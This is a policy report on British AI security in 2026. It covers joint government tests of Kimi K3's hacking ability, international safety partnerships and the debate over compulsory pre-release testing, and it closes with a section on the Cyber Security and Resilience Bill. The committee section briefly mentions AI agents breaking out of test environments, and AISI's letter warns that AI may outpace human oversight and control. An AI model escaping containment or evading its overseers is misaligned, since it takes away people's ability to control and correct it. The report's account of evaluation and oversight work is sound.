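Running any code the attacker chooses is the most serious outcome, because it can give the attacker control of the target. Kimi K3 never did this in the browser test, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed that attack, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

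The institutes described these results as preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, so they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on the browser test alone. They also tested the American closed models with safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer would get much less help with an attack from those models, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting one. The gap in what a criminal could get from the models is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

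In 2024 the institutes jointly tested unreleased American models with the developers' agreement. In 2026 they jointly tested a Chinese model that was already in public use. AISI published its evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that year as its own work.

### The renewed partnership with Canada

The UK and Canada announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The table compares the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) with the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

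| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and capabilities | Share expertise to support testing | Hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and new risks; use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting |
| Evaluation practice | Create ways to share expertise | Hold regular exchanges on methods and best practice |
| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | "Exploring" staff exchanges |
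| Coordinated evaluations | No specific plan | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations |
| Societal resilience | Research, with the US, on protecting the systems in which people use AI | Share lessons on building resilience at home |
| Standards | Exchange information on each country's work | Work together on compatible standards and choose priorities for common international ones |
| Computing power | Share resources, including some of AISI's priority access to British research computers | No mention |

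The most important change is in the clause on risks and capabilities, which lets the two institutes plan to exchange material too sensitive to publish, such as evidence that a hostile state is using a particular model. Five Eyes already has secure systems and rules for this, so the institutes do not have to create their own.

Regular exchanges on evaluation practice should make results easier to compare, since a model's score depends partly on how many attempts each institute allows. If the institutes also coordinated their evaluations, one could test a model's hacking ability and the other its safeguards, so that a developer would not have to support two separate sets of tests.

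The new text is weaker on staffing than the old one. In 2024 the governments said they would put measures in place for secondments, but more than two years later they were only exploring exchanges. They had also planned to work towards a memorandum of understanding, but the renewal was a news announcement that does not mention one.

"Societal resilience" means a country's ability to cope when AI causes harm, for example by keeping hospitals open during a cyber attack. The clause on it commits the governments only to sharing lessons. The standards clause could matter more to companies, because a supplier could prepare one set of evidence for both markets if both countries accepted the same security practices. But the governments have not yet named a standard or set a date.

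### Other partners and the EU

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI's evaluation of Mythos had attracted interest abroad, and Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work.

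Australia signed a memorandum the following month. The two institutes agreed to share research findings and information on frontier capabilities, and to work together on evaluation practice, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain therefore probably had more to share than Australia at first.

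The German institute was even newer. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish it (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Three weeks later the two governments promised to share evaluation practice, align research priorities and exchange expertise, including on what advanced AI means for cyber security.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the cooperation with the UK reflected Germany's EU membership and the powers of the EU AI Office, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. This limits what Germany can offer, because the AI Office, not the German government, enforces the AI Act's rules for frontier models.

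Other partnerships are narrower or less detailed. AISI has worked with Inria, a French research institute, since February 2024. The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* promises that the two countries' institutes will cooperate more closely on the science of evaluation. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued on 12 November, the UK and Norway agreed to work together on AI security, computing power and defence.

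AISI's main documented link with the EU AI Office is the international network of institutes, which includes the EU. Members compare testing methods, which is much less than sharing the evidence the AI Office can demand from developers.

### Whose consent is needed

Developers control their unreleased models, so two governments can agree to share everything and still have little to exchange about one. The UK-US memorandum reflects this by referring to "contracts". The table shows who would normally have to agree.

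| What one government wants to share | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Testing methods and software that its institute created | Its own |
| Results for a model already in public use | Usually only its own |
| Confidential results for an unreleased model | The developer's, if the contract with the institute requires it |
| Access to an unreleased model | The developer's and, for American models in 2026, in practice the US government's |
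| Secret intelligence | That of the agency that produced it |

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased American model and discovers that it can break into a type of router used in Canadian hospitals. AISI can tell the developer immediately. Its contract with the developer determines whether it can also give the test results to its Canadian counterpart, and AISI may have to ask permission or wait for the model's release. But the NCSC could probably warn its Canadian counterpart and the router's manufacturer about the flaw without revealing anything about the model.

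American developers also have to consider their own government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that by late June 2026 Anthropic had revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a directive from the Commerce Department. Stan reported that the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. AISI was testing Mythos 5 a month later, so it had either kept or regained access. The Commerce Department also includes CAISI and signed the 2024 memorandum with Britain.

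In July, sources told CNBC that the US government was deciding which organisations could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. It completed a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Without the published framework, British officials outside the discussions could not know when an ally might get access to a model.

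The September request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director rather than CAISI, so good relations between the two institutes were not enough to protect AISI's access. Even if the 2024 memorandum mentions sharing access to models, as AISI's description suggests, Britain could not have enforced it.

### The international network

The UK, the US and Canada also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with Australia, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

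The network works on methods that all its members can use. In July 2025 it published a joint test of AI agents, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the test covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security, and was meant to improve shared ways of testing agents.

A year later the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which is for evaluators outside governments and AI companies. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model, and record and check what happened. Members plan more guidance, particularly on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

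AISI noted in February 2026 that members had not settled how to test a complete AI system rather than just the model inside it. A bank's customer service agent, for example, may have access to account records that the model did not have during its original evaluation. Members have also considered how much to publish. The Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding details that would help attackers or let developers train their models on the test questions.

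The network's broad membership makes its methods more widely useful, but it is poorly suited to exchanging secrets because six of its ten members are outside Five Eyes. National interests also remain, and CAISI (2026) said in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. China, which produces many of the best open-weight models, is not a member.

### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

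On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, after AISI had briefed him by letter on growing risks. The UK will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US, China and the EU, in 2027. Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

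- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries.

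Almost any government could support the aims of the first and fourth guardrails. The second and third call for specific actions by developers that British law does not currently require. The EU already imposes duties on both points. In the US, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Other G20 members could reasonably ask why Burnham wants them to agree to reporting and outside checks that his own government has not made compulsory.

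The G20 includes both the US and China, unlike AISI's existing partnerships. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are normally not legally binding. A compact that both countries accept may have to leave open who the independent experts are, what they can see and what happens if they find a problem.

The offer of AISI's expertise is easier to carry out. AISI can train foreign officials, share software and test public models for other governments, but it cannot offer them an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Its staff have limited time, and helping another country leaves them less of it for their own tests. The government's November budget provided £500 million, but this has to cover frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

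### What the partnerships have changed

The partnerships have had the most effect on how governments test models. Several institutes use AISI's Inspect software, the network has agreed on guidance, and the Kimi K3 results show that British and American officials can test a new model together within a week. But AISI gives Inspect away, so other institutes might have adopted it without any agreement.

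There is much less public evidence that the partnerships have changed what developers do. The published accounts of the joint tests do not show that a developer delayed a release because two governments had tested its model rather than one. Some effects may be confidential, since a developer might quietly fix a weakness that a joint test found, and both institutes would have good reason not to describe it.

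The evidence would be stronger if Britain and Canada reported how many staff they had exchanged, or published a coordinated evaluation. It would also be stronger if one institute relied on another's results instead of repeating the tests, which would show that it trusted them and would save the developer time. A developer could also provide stronger evidence by confirming that it had changed a model's safeguards after a joint test.

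Another dispute over access would reveal the most about the partnership with the United States. If the White House again asked developers to withhold a model, CAISI could still share some of its own findings with AISI, provided the developer and the US government agreed. British officials could then begin warning hospitals and banks before testing the model themselves.

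## Would compulsory testing cost Britain access to models?

On 6 December 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models before release, because he believes Britain could lose access to the models. EU rules have delayed some AI products and kept a few out altogether, but most still reach European customers. The US government caused the only known interruption to AISI's early access to models in 2026, and Britain had no testing law at the time.

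### Reynolds's argument

Reynolds told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. His argument has four steps:

1. American companies build the most advanced models, and Chinese companies follow some time later.
2. If Britain made testing compulsory, those companies might withhold their models from it.
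3. Britain needs the models, both for its economy and to judge the risks they pose.
4. A testing law would therefore do Britain more harm than good.

He is largely right about where the models come from. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which disagrees with him about legislation, found that firms based in the US and China develop most of the advanced models, beyond British jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since it is based in London but belongs to an American company.

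In the interview, Reynolds moved between two kinds of law, one that slows AI development and one that requires testing. He said this was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*), because one country's law could not restrain a global race (Mills, 2026, *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models*). That is a good objection to a British slowdown, which American and Chinese developers would ignore, but a weaker one to testing, because a country can set conditions for what companies sell within its borders. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, made the same point about AI sold in Britain. The EU sets such conditions, and so do California, New York and Illinois, whose laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Regulating the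 Frontier*).

"Access" can also mean three different things. British businesses buy models that are on general sale, selected defenders can use restricted models such as Mythos, and AISI sees some models before release. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reported that officials fear AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. A developer angered by a British law could end that early access without losing any paying customers.

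### What came late to the EU

The EU offers the best available evidence on whether strict rules discourage companies from offering their products. Several well-known AI products launched there late or not at all.

| Product | In the EU | Stated reason | In Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's first chatbot | July 2023, four months after the US | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information | March 2023, with the US |
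| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | On iPhones in April 2025, about six months after the US | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law | By December 2024 |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Withheld in 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation | Available |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | February 2025, almost three months after the US | OpenAI named no particular law | Same delay as the EU |

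None of these companies was avoiding a safety test. All four decisions came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and the companies' stated reasons mostly concerned personal data and competition. Meta told Axios that its problem was data protection law. Britain had almost the same law, but Meta still planned to release the model there because it found British regulators more predictable. Developers may therefore care as much about how a regulator applies a rule as about the rule itself.

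The overall effect seems modest. In figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the EU and the UK differ by only four delayed or withheld releases per hundred, and some of that difference must come from the EU's other rules rather than its AI regulation. But this count gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model, and losing access to some models would harm Britain far more than losing others.

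### How the EU obtained Mythos

The EU waited much longer than Britain for Anthropic's most capable model. On 10 September 2026 the European Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, had access to Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this followed five months of negotiations and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Britain's AISI had evaluated the earlier Mythos Preview in April and was using Mythos 5 in its tests by July.

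The country without a law got the model first, which seems to support Reynolds, but either of two other factors could explain the delay without the AI Act. The first is that Anthropic had given Mythos only to a limited number of approved organisations, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and the White House had asked the company not to distribute it more widely. The second is that AISI had worked with Anthropic since 2024. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, but that may be a coincidence, because ENISA does not enforce the Act.

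Britain had no testing law, but that did not protect AISI's access when the White House intervened later that month. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was already worried by reports that AISI could not get some models for testing before release, despite developers' promises at Bletchley Park.

### What Britain would lose

The business committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to Britain's output each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Suppose that all this growth depended on the newest models, and that every one of them reached Britain three months late. The economy would always be a quarter of a year behind where it could have been, so annual output would be lower by about:

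£38 billion × 0.25 ≈ £9.5 billion

That is roughly 0.3 per cent of the UK economy. Such a delay would probably cost much less in practice, because companies take longer than three months to adopt a new model and can keep using the old one meanwhile. Losing the leading American models permanently would cost far more. British companies could turn to open-weight models, but that would make them more dependent on Chinese developers.

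Officials worry more about the effect on cyber security, with good reason. If a dispute removed a model from the British market, a ransomware gang abroad could still use it against a British hospital, but the hospital's staff could not use it to find the weaknesses first.

### What leverage Britain has

Britain has about 69 million people and the EU about 450 million, so a company that complies with the AI Act to keep its European customers might not do the same for a British law. Much depends on the extra cost. If Britain accepted the tests and reports that developers already prepare under the EU's Code of Practice, they would have little reason to leave because they would have little new work. They would be more likely to leave if Britain demanded different tests, because its market is small.

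California, New York and Illinois together have slightly more people than the UK. These states are a poor guide to whether a company would leave Britain, because American developers can hardly abandon their home market. But their laws already require developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, so a British law on the same subjects would require little that is new.

Some developers may even welcome intervention. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he had spoken to leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that "even they" were becoming worried about the pace of development, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to block the release of a model that poses an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic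 drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Neely warns that companies tend to propose limits they can meet. Still, a company that accepts such a power in the United States would find it awkward to leave Britain over a duty to allow tests.

The US government is a bigger obstacle. Suppose British law required an American developer to give AISI a model before selling it in Britain, and the White House told the company not to hand it over, as it did in September. The company would have to defy Washington, break British law or keep the model out of Britain, and it would probably choose the last. This is the most plausible way for Reynolds's fear to come true, and it could happen even if the developer had no objection to being tested.

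### Whether a law could reach open-weight models

Reynolds's objection does not apply in the same way to open-weight models, which a developer cannot keep out of Britain once it has published them. Meta withheld its Llama models from the EU through the licence, which gave companies based there no right to use them but did not stop criminals from downloading a copy.

For the same reason, a British law would give the government little control over these models after release. Parliament could require a developer with British offices or customers to assess a model before publishing its weights. It could also make cloud companies test open-weight models before offering them to British customers, or limit how banks and hospitals use them. It could not compel a Chinese laboratory with no business in Britain to assess its models, or stop a gang from running a model on its own computers.

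### The committee's case for legislation

*Guardrails for growth*, which the business committee published on 18 November, shares Reynolds's aim of a more productive economy but reaches the opposite conclusion. The committee argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents, such as AI agents breaking out of test environments, have damaged that trust. If so, going without a law also has an economic cost, although lost trust is harder to measure than a delayed product.

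The committee took evidence on 13 October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from four large developers and AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its report identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework:

- no definition of acceptable harms and levels of risk
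- no legal power for the state to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights
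- inadequate liability and compensation when AI causes harm
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

Reynolds's argument applies mainly to access, safety evidence and the power to halt deployment, because those could delay or prevent a sale. Protecting British whistleblowers or defining acceptable risk would give a developer little reason to withhold a model. The committee does not think a single law would be enough, and suggests combining rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

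The Joint Committee on Human Rights had made a similar case in September. Its 20 recommendations included a duty to look for and deal with risks, which would apply to both developers and organisations that use AI (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

The business committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make AISI itself the regulator, which would put the government's best technical staff in charge from the start. But developers may be willing to show AISI unreleased models and switch off their filters for it partly because it cannot punish them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator would protect AISI's relationships with developers only if Parliament limited what AISI had to pass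 on, because developers would treat the two as one body if every test result went straight to the regulator.

### AISI's letter and the MI6 chief's call

In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, AISI's directors gave the government another reason to act (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported.

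If developers use powerful models to build the next ones, a law that applies only when a model goes on sale may take effect too late. The committee's list covers earlier stages, but a British law would be hard to enforce in a Californian laboratory without American cooperation.

Burnham responded by setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and by offering developers AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He also suggested to MPs that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Byrne asked whether developers would follow his principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that his proposals came from conversations with the companies.

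Later that week Blaise Metreweli, who heads Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, Constantin reported. Her position is compatible with Reynolds's, since a norm does not have to be a law. But Britain has relied on such a norm since the Bletchley Park summit, and it has not ensured that AISI sees every important model in time.

### The superintelligence bill

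Some parliamentarians want to go much further than testing. On 8 September Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Burnham to support it and seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but backbench bills rarely become law without government support.

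Narayan, the AI minister, argued at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, as saying Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but such training is unlikely to be a crime. British copyright law also does little to restrict training abroad. Getty Images dropped part of its case against the developer Stability AI because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

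Narayan's argument also deals only with building a superintelligence in Britain, but Sobel's bill would ban using one there as well. Britain would keep its access to today's models under the bill. If an American company built a superintelligence, the bill would deliberately keep it out of Britain, but British law could not protect the country from its use elsewhere.

### Options between goodwill and a licence

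A law could make testing compulsory without requiring a licence for every release. Even the EU does not require such licences. The table sets out the main options, and the risk estimates in its last column are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Option | What a developer would have to do | What Britain would gain | Risk to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill, as now | Nothing | Tests of models whose developers agree | Developers or the White House can end access at any time |
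| Duty to notify | Tell the government about a new model and its main dangers before release | Time to request a test and prepare defences | Low |
| Duty to give access | Let AISI or an approved tester examine the model before release | Evidence that does not come from the developer | Moderate, or high if Washington objects |
| Power to stop a release | Delay, restrict or withdraw a model in Britain when ordered to | A way to act on an alarming result | High for the model concerned |
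| Licence | Wait for approval before every release | A government decision on each model | Highest |

A duty to notify would add little work for developers, because they already have to tell the European Commission about their largest models and could send Britain much the same information. It would not guarantee tests, but officials would no longer depend on the press or a friendly developer to learn that a model was coming. Parliament could also require developers to report serious incidents, which would close another gap the committee identified without delaying a release.

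A duty to give access would do more, and Reynolds's argument is strongest on this point. Parliament would have to decide how long a test could last and whether the developer had to switch off its safeguards. It would also need a rule for when the US government forbids a company to share a model. Parliament could accept CAISI's results in those cases. That would keep the model on sale in Britain, but it would also let the US government decide how much British officials learned about it.

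A power to stop a release would address the committee's complaint that nobody can act when the government and a company disagree about safety. However, it would apply only in Britain, so attackers elsewhere could still use the model. It would be most useful as a threat to make a developer fix a weakness before launch, and the strength of that threat would depend on how much the developer wanted to sell in Britain. A high threshold and a judge's decision, as in Anthropic's American draft, would reassure companies that officials could not block ordinary releases.

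Despite Reynolds's objections, ministers may acquire some of these powers through the AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

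## UK cyber security law for essential services, compared with EU law

Since 2018, UK law has required electricity companies, hospitals and other providers of essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious disruption. The duties are the same whether or not an attacker uses AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres and IT contractors, shorten the reporting deadline and raise fines. As of 6 December 2026, the bill was in its last stages but not yet law. The EU already has comparable rules, which cover more sectors and most central government departments.

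### The 2018 regulations

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 put an EU directive into UK law, and the UK kept them after Brexit. They cover operators of essential services in five sectors: energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Size thresholds exclude smaller companies. An electricity supplier, for example, is covered if it has more than 250,000 customers. Cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces have similar but lighter duties.

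An operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to its systems. The regulations do not list these measures, but the operator must consider "the state of the art", so the standard rises as technology changes. A company that took a month to install urgent updates might have satisfied its regulator in 2018, but it would find that delay harder to defend now that attackers exploit some flaws within days.

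The maximum fine under the regulations is £17 million. An operator must tell its regulator within 72 hours if an incident significantly disrupts its service, so an intruder who hides in a power company's network for months without interrupting anything may never trigger a report. The regulations also place no direct duties on most suppliers. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier that analyses blood tests for London hospitals, disrupted more than 10,000 appointments.

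### What the bill would change

The bill would bring four kinds of organisation into the regime:

- **Data centres** above a certain size, which house the computers that other organisations rely on.
- **Managed service providers**, companies that run or protect their customers' IT, often remotely. The bill covers large and medium ones.
- **Large load controllers**, which manage the flow of electricity to and from smart appliances.
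- **Critical suppliers**, which a regulator could designate one by one.

In a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister said that managed service providers have "deep access into their customers' systems". An attacker who breaks into one provider may therefore be able to reach hundreds of organisations.

A regulator would have to show, before designating a supplier as critical, that disruption is likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in some part of the UK, according to techUK's *What are the key areas of focus*. The test covers a supplier that stops working and one whose systems give attackers a way in. An objection in written evidence to MPs, published by UK Parliament, was that the bill would let regulators designate suppliers without setting baseline duties for them.

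Organisations would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would also have to report significant breaches that had not yet disrupted a service, which would bring hidden intrusions within the reporting rules. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that the government widened the test for reporting again in September.

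Data centres, digital services and managed service providers would also have to warn customers if an incident had probably harmed them. Criminals also send fake warnings. In a survey of 1,000 British adults for Exclaimer, which sells email software, 46 per cent said they had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer recommends that companies give customers an independent way to check messages.

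As introduced in November 2025, the bill set the maximum fine for serious failings at £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an electricity company with a turnover of £5 billion, the maximum would rise from £17 million to:

£5 billion × 0.04 = £200 million

For an IT contractor with a turnover of £40 million, 4 per cent is £1.6 million, so the £17 million limit would apply. Regulators would have to keep the fine proportionate, but the maximum would be more than 40 per cent of the contractor's annual turnover.

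### Where the bill stands

The House of Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026, seven months after its introduction, and the Lords examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can become law. Many of its duties will then need further regulations before companies have to meet them.

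### The AI clause

The bill contained no specific rules on AI when it left the Commons. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that parliamentarians complained of an "AI-shaped hole" during the Lords debate of 14 July. Alex Sobel, the Labour backbencher behind the superintelligence bill, had already proposed letting ministers shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported the plan but the government had not endorsed it. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a proposal by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones for AISI to have standards, inspection and enforcement powers.

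In August the government proposed additions to the bill, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). By early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, Howse reported.

On 19 October the government tabled its AI clause in the Lords. Telecompaper said the clause was meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith, who opposes the clause, wrote that it would let ministers regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world" and impose sanctions on those that refused inspections or tests. Both accounts could be accurate, because a power to investigate incidents may be broad enough to allow what Smith describes.

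The worldwide reach has a precedent in the 2018 regulations, which already apply to foreign cloud companies that serve British customers and require them to appoint a UK representative. Enforcement is harder. Britain could fine a developer with a London office, but it would struggle to collect money from one with no British staff or assets.

Smith also argues that a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. This is plausible when the company depends on a model that the developer runs. If an electricity network relied on such a model to balance supply and demand, a failure could cut off power to homes. A developer whose chatbot was used only to draft letters would not meet the test. Smith extends the argument to open-weight models, where it is weaker because a company runs its own downloaded copy, which keeps working even if the developer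 goes bankrupt.

Smith's complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, four months after the Commons passed the bill. MPs could still debate it on 24 November, but only as one of the Lords' changes and without the detailed committee work they had done on the original bill. Business Quarter's account of that day covers the reporting rules but does not mention the AI clause. The clause had no legal force on 6 December, whatever MPs decided.

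Ministers have yet to consult industry and write the regulations that would put the clause into practice. A statement on 12 October by the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gives the best indication of what they want. Ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, how to reduce AI risks that spread across organisations, and how to investigate AI incidents so that others could learn from them. A near miss might be an AI agent's failed attempt to enter a hospital's network, which nobody would have to report under the present rules.

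These aims are modest compared with Smith's description. They resemble the way aviation authorities collect reports of close calls, and would not by themselves make a developer test a model before release.

### A worked case: an electricity supplier and its IT contractor

An electricity supplier with two million household customers pays a 120-person contractor to maintain its computers remotely. A gang uses an AI agent to find a flaw in the contractor's remote-access software and enters the supplier's network overnight. The gang copies customer records and locks the system customers use to top up prepayment meters.

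**Energy.** Ofgem and the energy department jointly enforce the 2018 regulations on the supplier. Some households may lose power because they cannot top up, so the supplier should report the attack within 72 hours. The supplier keeps its own duty when it hires a contractor, so the regulators would examine how it controlled the contractor's access, for example whether it could cut the connection quickly. They could order improvements and impose a fine.

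**Data protection.** The Information Commissioner could investigate both companies, because both handled personal data. The contractor must tell the supplier about the breach without undue delay. The supplier must normally tell the commissioner within 72 hours, and must tell customers if the risk to them is high. In March 2025 the commissioner fined Advanced, an IT contractor to the National Health Service, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack. The attackers had entered through an account that did not require a second proof of identity.

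**Communications.** Ofcom would have little to do unless the attack also affected a telecoms company. Telecoms companies have separate security duties and can be fined up to 10 per cent of turnover for breaching them. Under the bill, Ofcom would also be involved if the gang had compromised a data centre housing the contractor's computers.

None of these authorities would need to prove that the gang used AI. The companies could point out that an AI-driven attack moved unusually fast, but that defence will weaken as such attacks become common, because companies are legally expected to keep their security up with the state of the art.

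The bill would change the contractor's position most. The contractor would have to notify the Information Commissioner and the NCSC within 24 hours, even if none of its customers had yet lost a service. If the contractor also served a hospital, the NCSC could warn the hospital to disconnect. The regulator could also warn the public or a foreign authority, according to Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Telecompaper reported that a government amendment would limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain's Five Eyes partners.

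The contractor's duty to warn its customers would begin only after it had sent its full report, which could be three days after it discovered the attack. An automated intruder could reach many customers in that time. A prudent contractor would call them at once, as many contracts already require. If the contractor had only 30 staff, it would be too small to count as a medium-sized provider, and the bill would place no duties on it unless a regulator designated it a critical supplier.

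### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has replaced the directive behind Britain's 2018 regulations with a stricter one, NIS2. It covers 18 sectors, including some that the British bill leaves out, such as food, waste, chemicals and some manufacturing. It also requires directors to approve their organisation's security measures and take training. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into their own law, and many were late.

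The Cyber Resilience Act covers products rather than services. Companies that make hardware or software for the EU market will have to design it securely and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The table compares the main rules. Its figures for the UK bill come from the version the government introduced.

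| | UK regulations of 2018 | UK bill | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Larger operators in five sectors; some digital services | The same, plus data centres, managed service providers, large load controllers and critical suppliers | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Makers, importers and distributors of hardware and software |
| First report | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
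| Fuller report | No fixed deadline | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, with a final report a month later | Within 72 hours, with a final report later |
| Maximum fine | £17 million | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | At least €10 million or 2% for the most important organisations | €15 million or 2.5% |
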